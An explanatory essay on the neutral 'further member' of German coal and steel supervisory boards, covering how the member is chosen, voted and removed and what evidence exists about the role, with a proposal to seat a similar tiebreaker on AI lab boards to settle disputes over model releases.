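# Neutral Tiebreaking Directors: German Coal and Steel Boards and the Case for One at AI Labs

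## Board votes, ties and the proposal for a neutral director

A neutral tiebreaking director is a board member whom two opposed groups of directors choose together, and whose vote settles questions on which the groups are evenly split. The best-known examples are in the German coal and steel industry. Since 1951, the boards that oversee those companies have had equal numbers of shareholder and employee members, plus one more. According to Eurofound's *Court sets stricter limits on coal, iron and steel co-determination* (1999), the shareholders' meeting elects this extra member on the proposal of a majority of both groups. German law calls this person the "further member"; "neutral member" is the plainer name. A board on which two groups have equal numbers of seats is a parity board, and an appointment that needs support from both groups is a joint choice.

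The proposal for AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, would use the same device to settle disputes between commercial and safety directors. A lab's board would have equal numbers of each, plus one neutral member acceptable to both groups. That member would decide tied votes on whether to train or release a model, but would have no special say over other ties, such as those on dividends or executive pay.

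Here, a "commercial director" is one who gives most weight to revenue and competition, and a "safety director" is one who gives most weight to preventing harm from the models. These labels describe outlooks, not classes of director under company law, and a person can hold both outlooks at once or change from one to the other over time.

A division between commercial and safety camps does fit one real boardroom dispute. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) described a longstanding division over his drive to build a successful business and over how fast the company should ship products and sign up customers, which had conflicted with board members' worries about safety. Yet the directors said they dismissed Altman because he had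 not been consistently candid with them, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the company's safety practices were not the reason. Sorting those directors into camps is fairly easy in hindsight, but it would have been much harder to write a rule beforehand that assigned each of them to one.

### What a board decides

A board typically picks the chief executive, oversees the managers and makes the largest decisions, such as whether to merge with another company. Managers do nearly everything else. The division of duties varies by country and, to a surprising degree, by company.

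American companies have a single board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most of the largest US companies, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. The company's bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' duties, so the board largely decides what to delegate. It can vote on model releases itself, assign them to a committee of directors, or leave them to the chief executive. Executives may also sit on the board, and the chief executive usually does, so the person at a lab who most wants a launch may have a vote on it.

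German stock corporations must have two boards. Companies with the European legal form, the SE, may choose between one and two, and most German ones keep two (Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt, *Corporate Governance in Germany*, 2025). The management board runs the company. The supervisory board appoints the managers for terms of up to five years, oversees them, and can dismiss them early only for a serious cause. Nobody may be a full member of both. Under the Stock Corporation Act (English text hosted by juris, a German legal database), the supervisory board may not take over the work of management, but the bylaws or the supervisory board itself must list types of transaction that need its consent. If it refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to override the refusal, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. A German supervisory board would therefore vote on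 a model release only if releases were on that list.

Shareholders elect some members of a German supervisory board and employees elect others. Schlaeppi and Marquardt (2021) stress in *The German Supervisory Board* that every member has the same legal duty, to act in the interests of the enterprise alone. Members elected by employees are therefore not the employees' delegates.

Delaware law would let a lab partly adopt labelled seats. A company's charter, its founding document, may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. A lab's founders could create a class of shares whose holders elect five of ten directors, and give those shares to a body concerned with safety. Those five directors would still form their own views on any particular launch.

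### How a motion passes, and why a tie fails

Boards decide by voting on motions, which are proposals that the board do some definite thing, such as approve a budget or postpone a launch. A vote counts only if a minimum number of directors, called a quorum, take part. Delaware's standard quorum is a majority of the total number of directors, though a company's bylaws may set it as low as one third. Once a quorum is present, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors at the meeting. On a board of ten, the standard quorum is six directors, and if all ten attend, a motion needs six votes.

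"Majority" means more than half. *Robert's Rules 102* (Wynn, 2025), a set of training slides on the standard American manual of meeting procedure, lists "half plus one" and "51%" as common misreadings. Five of nine votes, for example, is a majority, even though half plus one would be five and a half. Wynn also explains that a motion is lost if the vote is tied, and that the chair does not decide the outcome and the members do not have to vote again.

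A tied motion fails because it needs more than half the votes and gets exactly half. The rule doesn't favor caution or the status quo. If a board splits five to five on a motion to release a model, and nobody changes sides, it will also split five to five on a motion to hold the model back, and both motions will fail.

In Delaware, abstaining has the same effect as voting against a motion, because the motion needs a majority of the directors present. If all ten directors on a board attend and five vote in favour, four vote against and one abstains, the motion fails. It would pass under a rule that counted only the votes cast.

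Companies can adopt a different rule for ties, such as a casting vote, which gives a sitting member an extra vote. Most German companies with more than 2,000 employees have one under a 1976 statute. If the supervisory board ties, the chair, whom the shareholders' side elects, has two votes in a second ballot. Eurofound points out that this lets the chair settle the matter in the shareholders' favour. Delaware similarly allows a charter to give one director more votes than the rest. In both cases the extra vote goes to an existing board member, who may well belong to one of the groups. The neutral member is an additional person whom neither group can appoint alone.

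### An invented dispute over six weeks

In a hypothetical case, a lab has ten directors, five commercial and five safety. Its engineers have just finished a new model. A rival released a comparable one a few days ago, and the sales staff want to release the lab's model immediately. The safety directors want six more weeks of testing.

The commercial directors expect customers to sign contracts with the rival and not come back. The safety directors think the tests so far have been too short to show what the model will do when people try to misuse it. Neither group can prove its forecast before the vote.

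Suppose a commercial director on a lab's board moves to release a model on Monday. The vote is five to five, so the motion fails. A safety director then moves to hold the model for six weeks while testing continues, and that motion also fails five to five. Whether customers get the model on Monday now depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the board passes no motion.

Adding the neutral member brings the board to eleven votes. A majority is still six, so each group of five is one vote short. If the neutral member thinks the testing is adequate, the first motion passes six to five. If not, it fails five to six, and the second motion can pass with the same six votes.

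### Three things people call deadlock

A deadlock is a tied vote, or a refusal to vote, that stops a board from making a decision it has to make. The word can also mean a failure to agree on new directors. Distinguishing between tied votes, boycotts and empty seats is useful because a neutral member does not help equally with all of them.

The invented dispute is a tied vote. Every director attends and votes, and the board can still pass other business the same afternoon. The law offers little help with such a tie. Under the Delaware Code, any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to appoint a custodian to keep the company running when its directors are too divided to act. But the division must be harming the business or threatening it with irreparable injury, and the stockholders must be unable to end it themselves. A six-week delay to one product would probably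 seldom meet that test. A tie over one question about one model therefore stands unless the company has its own rule for breaking it.

In a **boycott**, some directors stay away so that the board has no quorum. The five safety directors in the invented dispute do not need a boycott to defeat the release motion, since their votes already defeat it, but a boycott would let them stop the board from passing anything else, including the budget. Delaware's standard quorum for a board of ten is six, so the five directors who attend cannot pass a motion. They cannot act without a meeting either, because that requires the consent of every director. On a ten-member German supervisory board, the standard quorum is half the members, so the five who attend could pass their motion by five votes to none.

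Small boards are much easier to block, since a German supervisory board needs at least three members to take part in any resolution. ADVANT Beiten's *Boycotting the Supervisory Board by Permanent Absence* describes a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Two shareholders each held half of a company with a three-member supervisory board. The managers wanted to press claims against a group of heirs and needed the board's approval. One board member, who belonged to that group, stopped coming to meetings, and the board could no longer decide anything.

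On 9 January 2024 the court held that a judge could not appoint an additional member to bring the board up to the three it usually needs for a vote. According to Rödl & Partner's *Boycott on the supervisory board* (2025), the court reasoned that an absent member can return at any time, so her seat is not vacant. But the court also held that the two remaining members could vote to ask a court to remove her, even without a third. ADVANT Beiten, a law firm, doubts that this will help many companies, because one of the remaining members may well side with the absent one. Shareholders can remove a member themselves, but the law normally requires three quarters of the votes cast, so neither owner of a company split in halves can do it alone.

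The same firm mentions that companies with two equal shareholders often seat a neutral member beside one representative of each, so the device is also used by private arrangement outside coal and steel. A neutral member can't stop a boycott from blocking a three-member board, because all three have to take part, but can on a board of eleven. A Delaware board of that size has a quorum with a majority of six, so it can still meet if five directors stay away and the neutral member attends. The German coal and steel statute, as given in lexmea's *Montan-Mitbestimmungsgesetz*, requires at least half the members to take part, which also means six of eleven. Under either rule, neither group can shut the board down unless the neutral member stays away too.

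If directors can't agree on new appointments, the board itself can gradually shrink, whereas a tie blocks only one decision. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a blog post on press reporting from November 2023, Willison noted that OpenAI's directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed members. As a result, the board had shrunk to six people by the time it dismissed Altman.

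Under Delaware's standard rule, a majority of the directors still in office may fill an empty seat, so an evenly split board cannot fill one. (If the stockholders cannot elect successors, the Court of Chancery may appoint a custodian without proof of injury to the business.) Empty seats still count when the quorum is calculated. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the only director left on a three-seat board issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either, because one director out of three is not a quorum, even when the other two seats are empty.

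A neutral member could break a tie over who should fill an ordinary vacancy, if the company's rules allowed it. But filling the neutral seat itself requires support from both groups. Directors split over six weeks of testing would first have to agree on a new neutral member, and until they did, the board would again have five directors on each side and no one to break a tie.

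## How German coal and steel companies choose a neutral board member

The neutral member's seat comes from a 1951 statute, the Montan-Mitbestimmungsgesetz. *Montan* refers to coal, iron and steel, and *Mitbestimmung*, usually translated as co-determination, means the employees' share in running a company. The statute covers companies in those industries that normally employ more than 1,000 people. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951) is an English translation that includes amendments up to 2015. Its procedure for choosing the neutral member is in substance the same as in the original law, which is translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Co-Determination Law*.

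After the Second World War, the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel, lay in the British zone of occupation. Some union leaders blamed German business for bringing Hitler to power and wanted the state to take over heavy industry. By 1947, the union leader Hans Böckler and others were asking instead for equal numbers of employee and shareholder members on supervisory boards, and the British agreed. In the archival history *Mitbestimmung in der Montanindustrie*, Thum (1982) counts 25 companies in the British zone where this parity began in 1947 and 1948.

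In 1950 the Allies required these companies to reorganise under German company law, which then gave employees no board seats. The metalworkers' union announced a strike vote. On 27 November Chancellor Konrad Adenauer objected in a letter to Böckler, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces in part. He wrote that workers could strike over collective bargaining, but that this strike could only be meant to force a decision on parliament.

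Adenauer then became the mediator. Five union negotiators and five employers met from 19 January 1951, and three days later the talks nearly collapsed. According to Thum, one of the two sticking points was the eleventh board member. The employers wanted the shareholders' meeting to choose this person freely, which would have let the shareholders pick someone close to them. The unions insisted that the two groups on the board had to agree on the choice. Adenauer stepped in again, the parties reached a deal on 25 January, and the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, passed the Act on 10 April. According to Eurofound, the Act covered 105 companies in 1951, 71 of them in mining.

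Adenauer needed the unions' support for the Schuman Plan, which set up a common West European market for coal and steel. For this reason, Thum calls it a myth that the Act was a victory for a determined workforce, as many union histories describe it.

### Eleven seats and who may fill them

The standard board under the Act has eleven seats. The shareholders' meeting formally elects all eleven members but freely chooses only five.

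| Seats | Number | Who really chooses | Do the eligibility bars apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder representatives | 4 | Shareholders' meeting | No |
| Shareholders' further member | 1 | Shareholders' meeting | Yes |
| Employee representatives | 4 | Works councils (for two of the four, from union federations' proposals) | No |
| Employees' further member | 1 | Works councils, from union federations' proposals | Yes |
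| Neutral member | 1 | The other ten propose and the shareholders' meeting elects | Yes |

Employees in each plant elect a works council to represent them. The shareholders' meeting must accept the works councils' choices for the five employee seats.

The Act uses the term "further member" for three people, one on each side and the eleventh, but only the eleventh is the neutral member. The government's bill had called all three "independent". Schöne (1951), who sat in the Bundestag at the time, explains in *Das parlamentarische Werden des Mitbestimmungs-Gesetzes* that the Bundestag preferred "further" because every board member ought to be independent. He adds that, for the same reason, the Act gives all members the same rights and duties and frees them from orders and instructions.

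Because of that sentence, the neutral member has one vote and no special power over ties. The vote covers everything the board decides, from a new blast furnace to the dismissal of the chief executive, and it settles the matter whenever the other ten members split evenly.

None of the three further members may represent a union, an employers' association or a federation of either, or be in the permanent employment or service of one. They also may not have held such a position in the year before the election, be active in the company as an employee or employer, or have a significant economic interest in it.

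The bars cover jobs and financial interests but not opinions, and they leave gaps. The one-year wait applies only to posts with unions and employers' associations, so a manager who left the company last month could be eligible if he kept no significant economic interest in it. The first bar is also looser than the one in the government's bill, which excluded any union "functionary". The upper house, the Bundesrat, thought that word too vague, and the Bundestag chose "representative" instead. According to Schöne, it meant to exclude prominent people whom the public automatically associates with one side.

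The boards could easily have had three neutral members. Before the January talks, Gerhard Schröder, the Christian Democrats' expert on co-determination (no relation to the later chancellor), suggested that public authorities should fill three of the eleven seats. Some members of parliament, who compared the January agreement to a deal between two "monopolists", later proposed that all three further members represent the public. They had civil servants from the federal ministries in mind. Most of their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because they doubted that anyone suitable could represent the general interest independently. Each side therefore got a further member it trusted, and the argument over neutrality was then only about the eleventh seat.

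### One nomination that fails at every stage

Section 8 of the Act governs the choice of the neutral member. The section is long and is easiest to understand through a case.

When the neutral member of a steel company's board retires, five members remain on the shareholders' side and five on the employees' side. To propose a replacement to the shareholders' meeting, these ten members need at least six votes in favor, including at least three from each side. A candidate can therefore be proposed even if two members on each side object, but any three members of one side can block a candidate. The legal scholar Sandrock writes that neutral persons must have the confidence of all members of the board, but the Act does not require unanimous support.

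The former bank director gets all five votes from the shareholders' side and two from the employees' side. Seven of ten votes is a majority, but he fails because he needs at least three from the employees' side.

If he had won that vote, the shareholders' meeting could still have declined to elect him. When employers and unions made their agreement in January 1951, they intended the board's proposal to bind the meeting. The Act expressly binds the meeting to the works councils' candidates, but has no such rule for the neutral member. It covers the case where the meeting doesn't elect the board's candidate, and at this stage the meeting doesn't have to give reasons. Schöne read the final text to mean that the meeting could pass over the board's candidate only for an important reason, but the Act's wording attaches that condition only to the later stages.

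After either failure, each side of the board elects two members of a four-person **mediation committee**. The Act does not specify whether committee members may also sit on the board, and the two historical accounts disagree. Schöne recalls an agreement to use outsiders, while Thum describes the four as members of the supervisory board. The committee has one month to give the shareholders' meeting a list of three candidates.

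A side that boycotts the committee would let the other side write the list alone. The committee can act with only two members if one side fails to elect its two people, or if they miss a meeting without a good excuse.

At the steel company, all four attend and propose an engineering professor, a former mayor and a retired judge. The shareholders' meeting is supposed to elect one of the three. The German text of juris' *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer in den Aufsichtsräten und Vorständen* (1951) uses the verb *soll*, which is weaker than "must". Schöne explains that the legislators meant it as an obligation unless there is an important reason to refuse. The Act's main example of such a reason is that none of the three can be relied on to work productively for the company's benefit. The meeting has to record its refusal in a resolution and give its reasons. The steel company's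 shareholders refuse all three, saying that none has ever worked in heavy industry.

The mediation committee can then ask the higher regional court whether the refusal was justified. If the court decides it was not, the meeting must elect one of the three, and the company gets a neutral member from a list that both sides helped write. In this case, however, the court accepts the shareholders' reasons, so the committee has to propose three more people under the same rules. It finds three with industrial experience, but the meeting refuses them because of their ties to competitors. The committee goes back to court, and the court again sides with the shareholders.

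The shareholders' meeting may now elect the neutral member on its own initiative and no longer needs any votes from the employees' side. It elects the former bank director, whom three employee members had voted down at the start. The eligibility rules still apply, so the shareholders could not have picked their own chief executive or an official of the employers' association.

### What the last step does to the bargaining

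The Bundestag argued over this last step until just before the final vote. In January the unions had wanted a standing "senate", with equal numbers from each side, to name three candidates. The shareholders' meeting would have had to accept one of them. The government's bill included such senates, but a parliamentary committee replaced them with a mediation committee for each company, consisting of two people from each side and a chair appointed by the federal government. If the shareholders' meeting elected none of the mediation committee's three candidates within two months, that committee would appoint the neutral member. The unions opposed this because they expected that a government-appointed chair would always vote with the owners.

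At the bill's second reading, the Christian Democrats removed the chair and let the shareholders' meeting make the final choice. The left protested that the shareholders' representatives now had every reason not to agree to anyone, since their own side would choose if no agreement was reached. In Schöne's report of the debate, the "compulsion to agree" had become a "compulsion not to agree". The Christian Democrats responded with an amendment that let the shareholders' meeting refuse a list only for important reasons. The Social Democrats wanted the procedure to end with a binding list of three, but their proposal was defeated.

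The smaller Free Democratic Party had already said it would vote against the whole Act, and it then looked as if the Social Democrats might do the same. The Bundestag interrupted its sitting for talks, which Adenauer joined. The version that followed passed with the votes of the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats. It still gave shareholders the final decision, but required two lists, written reasons and a court's review.

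Two people involved at the time drew opposite conclusions about who had won. Schöne thought that so many obstacles stood before the last step that the ten board members in practice had to agree again. Robert Pferdmenges, a Christian Democratic member of parliament who had negotiated for the employers, focused on that last step. Shortly before the Act passed, American banks and industrial associations were threatening to withdraw finance from the companies unless the owners kept ultimate control. According to a record Thum found, Pferdmenges replied that the shareholders' meeting would ultimately elect the eleventh man, so nobody could force an unwelcome one on the owners. He made the same point in a message to Adenauer, which suggests that he was not merely calming the lenders.

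The two views are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every possible candidate falls on a scale from 0, the employees' ideal, to 10, the shareholders' ideal. A list from the mediation committee would produce a neutral member at 5, and the shareholders' meeting, choosing alone, would pick a 9. If the shareholders have a one in four chance of reaching the last step, refusing every compromise gets them a 6 on average (a quarter of 9 plus three quarters of 5). They therefore have little reason to accept a 5 in the first vote, except to save time and legal costs. The employees can make the same calculation, so they should settle for a 6.

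The figure would be 9 if the shareholders were certain to reach the last step, and 5 if they could never reach it. The last step therefore shifts the choice in the shareholders' favour even when nobody uses it, though the obstacles to reaching it limit the shift. Section 8 gives the employees no offsetting advantage, because they cannot get a free choice at any stage, however long they hold out.

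The shareholders' meeting seems unlikely to gain the choice by the route in the steel company's case, because a court would have to agree, on two separate occasions, that there was a good reason to refuse all three candidates. But the Act also gives the meeting the choice "if no proposal is submitted", and this could be a much shorter route. The mediation committee has four members, no chair and no rule for ties. If the two members elected by the shareholders' side attend and reject every name, there may be no list of candidates. The choice could then go to the shareholders' meeting, so only the employees' two members need the committee to produce a list.

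The phrase might cover only a missing second list, and a court might refuse to let the shareholders benefit from a failure their own people caused. The Act doesn't settle either question. The court stage has a further weakness, because only the mediation committee can challenge a refusal, and the Act has no rule for a two-to-two split over whether to do so.

Delay gives the employees some leverage, however. While the seat is empty, the other ten members can still meet and vote, but the shareholders' side has only five votes, so it cannot appoint a manager or approve a large investment unless at least one employee member agrees. A company in a hurry to replace its chief executive might well accept a neutral member at 5 rather than spend a year in court hoping for one at 9.

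In the first vote, both sides choose the German neutral member together. If they fail to agree, the law gives the choice to one side rather than leaving the seat empty or giving it to an outsider, but only after a slow procedure that may not reach that point. This fallback matters for anyone who wants to copy the device.

### Removal

Removing a neutral member is much harder than blocking the appointment. The shareholders' meeting can dismiss the shareholders' members under ordinary company law. It can also dismiss employee members if the works councils propose it. If a union federation proposed the member, the federation must first request the dismissal. Most members therefore answer to a group that can seek their removal.

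Only a court can remove the neutral member before the term ends, and it needs good cause and a request from at least three members of the supervisory board. Those three can all come from one side, so either side can start proceedings alone. The other ten members cannot dismiss the neutral member just because they have changed their minds, even if they all agree. An unwelcome vote is unlikely to count as good cause, because the Act frees every member from instructions.

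The neutral member is therefore safest once in office, but would again need three votes from each side to serve a second term.

### Boards of 15 and 21

The 1951 Act lets a company's articles provide for a board of 15 members if its nominal capital exceeds 10 million euros, and 21 if it exceeds 25 million. Each side then has seven or ten members, and there is still only one neutral member.

A second statute followed in 1956, because the first had no rules for groups of companies. As mergers created larger groups, a parent company not covered by the Act could instruct subsidiaries that were, which would have left their parity boards little to decide. Sandrock notes that one company tried to escape the 1951 Act by moving its management to a parent company that did not meet the Act's criteria. The amended text in juris' *Gesetz zur Ergänzung des Gesetzes über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer*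 (1956) covers parent companies that are not mainly in coal or steel themselves but whose subsidiaries give the group that character. Subsidiaries meet this test if they produce at least a fifth of the group's sales, after subtracting bought-in materials and services, or employ more than a fifth of its workforce.

A parent company's board normally has 15 members: seven for the shareholders, seven for the employees and the neutral member. If the company's capital exceeds 25 million euros, its articles can raise the number to 21, with ten on each side. The 1956 act doesn't give each side a further member of its own, so the four eligibility bars apply only to the neutral member. The section 8 procedure and the rule on removal also apply to parent companies.

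On a board of eleven, the three votes that section 8 requires from each side are a majority of that side. Neither statute gives a new figure for boards of 15 or 21, and both apply the rule "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). If the figure stays at three, a candidate for a 21-member board could go forward with eight shareholder votes and three employee votes, even though seven of the ten employee members objected. A court might well decide that the figure must rise with the size of the board. Anyone writing a similar rule for another company could avoid the problem by requiring a majority of each side.

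The 1956 act also takes some decisions away from the neutral member. When a company under either statute owns a quarter or more of another company, its managers need a supervisory board resolution before they use its votes there to appoint or remove directors, dissolve the other company or transfer its assets. That resolution requires only a majority of the members elected by the shareholders. On a standard board of eleven, three members could therefore approve the closure of a subsidiary even if the neutral member and all five employee members objected.

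### The employees' veto over the labour director

The 1951 Act gives employees another safeguard besides the neutral member. Section 13 requires every company to have a labour director, a full member of the management board who is responsible for personnel and social matters. Most appointments to the management board need only a simple majority of the supervisory board, so the five shareholder members and the neutral member can together choose a finance director whom all the employee members oppose. But they cannot appoint or dismiss a labour director if a majority of the employee members vote against it.

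On a board of eleven this takes three votes, and the neutral member cannot override them. The rule was already in the January agreement, and the Bundestag kept it despite attempts to replace it with a simple majority or a purely numerical threshold. According to Schöne, the rule exists because the manager with special responsibility for the workforce needs the workforce's trust. The bill had also listed personal qualities, such as a commitment to defending employees' human dignity. The Bundestag dropped these, reasoning that every manager should have them, and relied on the voting rule instead.

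The employees thus had a say in who would settle a tie on most decisions, and a veto over the post that mattered most to them. The veto is the stronger protection where it applies, because it does not depend on anyone else's judgement, but it can leave the post empty, whereas a neutral member's vote always produces a decision.

The 1956 act kept the post of labour director but omitted the two sentences that let the employee members block an appointment or dismissal. At a parent company with a board of 15, the seven shareholder members and the neutral member can therefore appoint a labour director even if all seven employee members vote against it.

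## What neutral members have done in German boardrooms

Coal and steel co-determination has shrunk from 105 companies in 1951 to fewer than 25, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), the research foundation of the German trade unions. BDA, the German employers' federation, argues in *70 years of co-determination in the coal and steel industry* that only the exceptional situation after the Second World War can explain the arrangement. That may well be true of its origins, but an arrangement invented for one crisis can still work in another setting. The neutral members' record matters more to anyone thinking of copying them, but there is little evidence about it.

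### Counting the deciding votes

It is hard to establish how often a neutral member has cast the deciding vote, because supervisory boards do not publish their votes. Companies usually treat even much less delicate information, such as which transactions need the board's consent, as highly confidential. Höpner and Müllenborn (2010) considered including those transactions in the measure of employee influence on boards they designed in *Mitbestimmung im Unternehmensvergleich*, but left them out mainly for this reason.

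Researchers have therefore tended to ask board members what happened. In November 1967 the federal government appointed nine academics, chaired by the legal scholar Kurt Biedenkopf, to evaluate experience with co-determination. The Biedenkopf commission reported in early 1970. It had sent out a questionnaire and interviewed 55 people who held office under the co-determination rules, for one to two and a half hours each. It promised them anonymity, and the experts whom employers and unions had assigned to the commission did not attend the interviews.

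*Der Bericht der Mitbestimmungskommission*, a critique of the commission's report, concluded that these interviews could suggest hypotheses but could not serve as proof. The commission itself had said they were not strictly a representative survey. The commission also did not use existing sociological surveys, and its members were mainly lawyers and economists. The critique points out that interviewers with such similar backgrounds can easily distort the answers they get. Any count of deciding votes from these interviews would depend on what board members remembered and chose to tell, and no outsider could check it against the minutes.

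The report changed the debate. According to the critique, opponents of wider co-determination could no longer maintain several of their claims. Yet no member of the commission wrote a minority opinion in favour of extending parity boards to other industries. According to the critique, the commission's members may have felt some pressure to conform and may have been anticipating a political compromise, so the lack of a minority opinion should not be read as a verdict on neutral members.

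Another reason to expect few deciding votes is that the other ten members normally split evenly only if each group votes as a bloc. If one employee member sides with the shareholders, the shareholders don't need the neutral member's vote.

Members on the same side of the board can have different interests. Sadowski (2021), in *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany*, writes that large and small shareholders may want different investment strategies, and that employee members may belong to different unions. He cites a 2004 survey of large German companies in which 57% of the shareholders' members held their seats for reasons other than owning shares. These members were former managers, consultants or, in large companies, representatives of the public. Boards of large companies usually meet four times a year, so they have few chances to tie.

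### Three neutral members in 82 large companies

Höpner and Müllenborn's index gives a company one point for each of five signs of employee influence. They began with the 100 largest companies in Germany by value added, left out three banks governed by public law, and obtained complete 2008 data for 82 of the remaining 97.

| Sign of employee influence | Companies with it, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Employees have half the seats on the supervisory board | 70 |
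| Employees have half the seats on the audit committee, or on the board itself if it has no such committee | 53 |
| The board's deputy chair is a union official from outside the company | 21 |
| The labour director is a union member | 14 |
| The company is under the 1951 Act and so has a neutral member | 3 |

The three companies in the sample with a neutral member were the coal group RAG, the steelmaker Salzgitter, and ArcelorMittal Bremen, the German subsidiary of a foreign steel group. They were the only companies to score all five points. Germany had other neutral members at smaller coal and steel companies, which the sample did not include.

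The index measures potential influence rather than conduct, so ArcelorMittal Bremen would get the same point whether its neutral member had settled a dozen disputes or none. Höpner and Müllenborn acknowledge that employee members could, in an extreme case, have every advantage the index counts and still always vote with the shareholders. They add that researchers agree that potential and actual influence are closely linked in practice, and cite a 1984 study that found this.

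Eight companies scored four points, including Volkswagen, Deutsche Post and the energy company RWE. None had a neutral member, so each must have had all four of the other signs. On the index, they differ from the three coal and steel companies only in lacking a neutral member, which makes them the natural comparison for judging what a neutral member adds.

The comparison is still poor, because three companies are very few and delivering letters or making cars has little in common with mining coal. The 1951 Act also gives employee members a veto over the labour director, so even a clear difference between the two groups might not be due to the neutral member. The eight do show that employees can have a strong position on a board without a neutral member.

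### Why nearly every decision is unanimous

Coal and steel boards are commonly said to vote rarely and to make nearly all their decisions unanimously. If so, neutral members have seldom decided anything with their votes. The unanimity may not be due to their presence, since boards evidently can avoid open fights without a neutral member. Boards under the 1976 statute have none, and their chairs rarely use the casting vote, according to Höpner and Müllenborn. When they wrote in 2010, though, the two had the impression that contested votes were becoming more common again.

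Unanimous votes on coal and steel boards can be interpreted in two main ways. In the first interpretation, both sides settle because of how they expect the neutral member to vote. Suppose a steel company's managers want to close a rolling mill and dismiss all 800 workers, while the employee members want to keep it open. Both sides expect the neutral member to accept the closure if 500 of the workers get jobs at other plants. Neither side expects to do better by forcing a vote, so they agree on those terms and the board approves them unanimously.

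On the second reading, the neutral member has little effect on the outcome. Either the managers, the board's chair and the works council settled the closure among themselves weeks before the meeting, or the managers expected trouble and never proposed it.

Under both readings, the real bargaining probably takes place before the meeting, so evidence of early talks favours neither. The readings differ on whether the two sides would have agreed to other terms if someone else had been the neutral member.

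Dorothea Brinkmann-Herz studied these boards more directly in a 1972 book on how they made decisions. *Zur Eignung des Aufsichtsrats als Organ der Mitbestimmung im Unternehmen*, a long review of the book, describes her method and disputes her conclusions. She interviewed board members of coal and steel companies about past decisions, hoping to show that co-determination there was useful. Because people remember their own actions better than other people's, she asked each member when they had looked into a proposal from the managers, what doubts they had about it, and whom they had told.

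She concluded that a supervisory board was the wrong place for co-determination. Boards had objected to the managers' proposals extremely rarely and had never rejected a candidate for the management board. A few people largely settled the choice of a new manager before the board voted, and some of them, such as the existing managers, were not board members. The managers dealt mainly with the board's chair, who came from the shareholders' side in every company she studied. Employee members had less contact with the managers and spoke mostly to the head of personnel, mainly about personnel matters. She inferred that the managers pursued aims tilted against the employees.

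These findings fit the second reading rather well. The review replies that a board can influence managers without acting, because they know it could. If employees sit on the board, managers won't propose anything that ignores employees' interests, so the employee members have nothing to object to. Similarly, a board may never have rejected a candidate because nobody proposed an unacceptable one. The review also argues that private talks stay within limits set by what a formal vote would produce.

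This is a good argument against inferring weakness from silence, but it does not show that the boards were strong. The review concedes that informal talks can decide a matter in advance, leaving the board only to approve it. Its argument also concerns employee representation as a whole. If managers feared a vote on the rolling mill, they may have feared the five employee members, the neutral member's likely support for them, or a strike.

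The review's more serious criticism is of the interviews. Asking board members whether others came to share their doubts amounts to asking whether they are good at their job, and few people answer that honestly. Co-determination was also politically contested at the time, so some may have shaped their answers to help their side. Brinkmann-Herz did not specify how many objections would be enough to show that a board was effective, either.

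The review also offers an explanation for the boards' unanimity that doesn't involve the neutral member. Coal and steel companies were in structural difficulty, and companies in difficulty tend to avoid internal fights so that they can present a united front to outsiders. Their boards might therefore have been unanimous under almost any voting rule.

Later work on co-determination in general also suggests that what happens outside the meeting matters. *Bericht der Kommission Mitbestimmung* (Bertelsmann Stiftung and Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, 1998) found that works council members use their board seats mainly to gain information and more room to act. *Mitbestimmung im Aufsichtsrat* (Eichmann and Schadauer, 2026) found that employee members of Austrian boards get results through preliminary talks and informal coordination. Neither study is about neutral members. In a coal and steel company, the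 neutral member might be central to these talks, carrying offers between the two sides, or might hear the result on the day of the meeting, and the recorded vote would be eleven to none in both cases.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most promising test would be to follow a company through a change of neutral member. When a former bank director replaces a former union lawyer, closures should start to eliminate more jobs if the neutral member's expected vote matters, even though every vote is still unanimous. If the two sides settle everything without regard to the neutral member, the terms should stay the same. The test works best when the previous member left because of death or illness. Otherwise, the shareholders may have become stronger and obtained both a friendlier neutral member and better terms.

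A vacancy in the neutral seat would also help test the two readings, because the shareholders' side then needs help from at least one employee member. If the first reading is right, the employees should get better terms while the seat is empty, or the managers should hold back contentious proposals until it is filled. If the second is right, little should change.

Minutes that record only the final vote are of little use for either test. A researcher would need the managers' dated drafts and a dated list of the proposals they withdrew, to see whether, for example, they cut a planned 800 dismissals to 300 after talking with the neutral member. Thum's archival history contains records of this kind for the negotiations over the Act in 1951. Researchers could use similar files from companies that have since closed to learn how the boards worked in later decades.

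Companies that left coal and steel co-determination but remained large enough for the 1976 statute exchanged a neutral member for a chair with a casting vote. Comparing their bargains before and after is a weak test of the neutral member's effect. Companies leave because their size, structure or business has changed, and any of those changes could easily alter the bargains too.

If expectations about how the neutral member would vote produced the German settlements, an AI lab could hope for something similar by adding such a seat to its board. But the settlements may instead have come from managers, unions and works councils who had dealt with each other for years, and a new seat would not bring those relationships to a lab.

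### What studies of company performance can show

Most researchers who study German parity boards have tested whether they harm or help a company's profits, share price, productivity or employment. Höpner and Müllenborn explain that the results have long been inconsistent because nearly all German companies with more than 2,000 employees have a parity board, which leaves no adequate control group of large companies without one. Researchers who compare companies above and below that threshold therefore end up comparing large companies with smaller ones.

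One way around this is to study change over time, for instance by comparing the same companies before and after the 1976 statute, or by looking at what happened when a court ruled on whether a company came under the co-determination laws. Sadowski reviews six recent studies that look for cause and effect in this way, without a randomised experiment. They test the "hold-up" theory, which predicts that employees with power on the board will demand a larger share once investors have committed their money, so investors will commit less. The studies mostly contradict this theory, finding positive or at least non-negative effects, even on shareholders' wealth, and considerable benefits for the core workforce.

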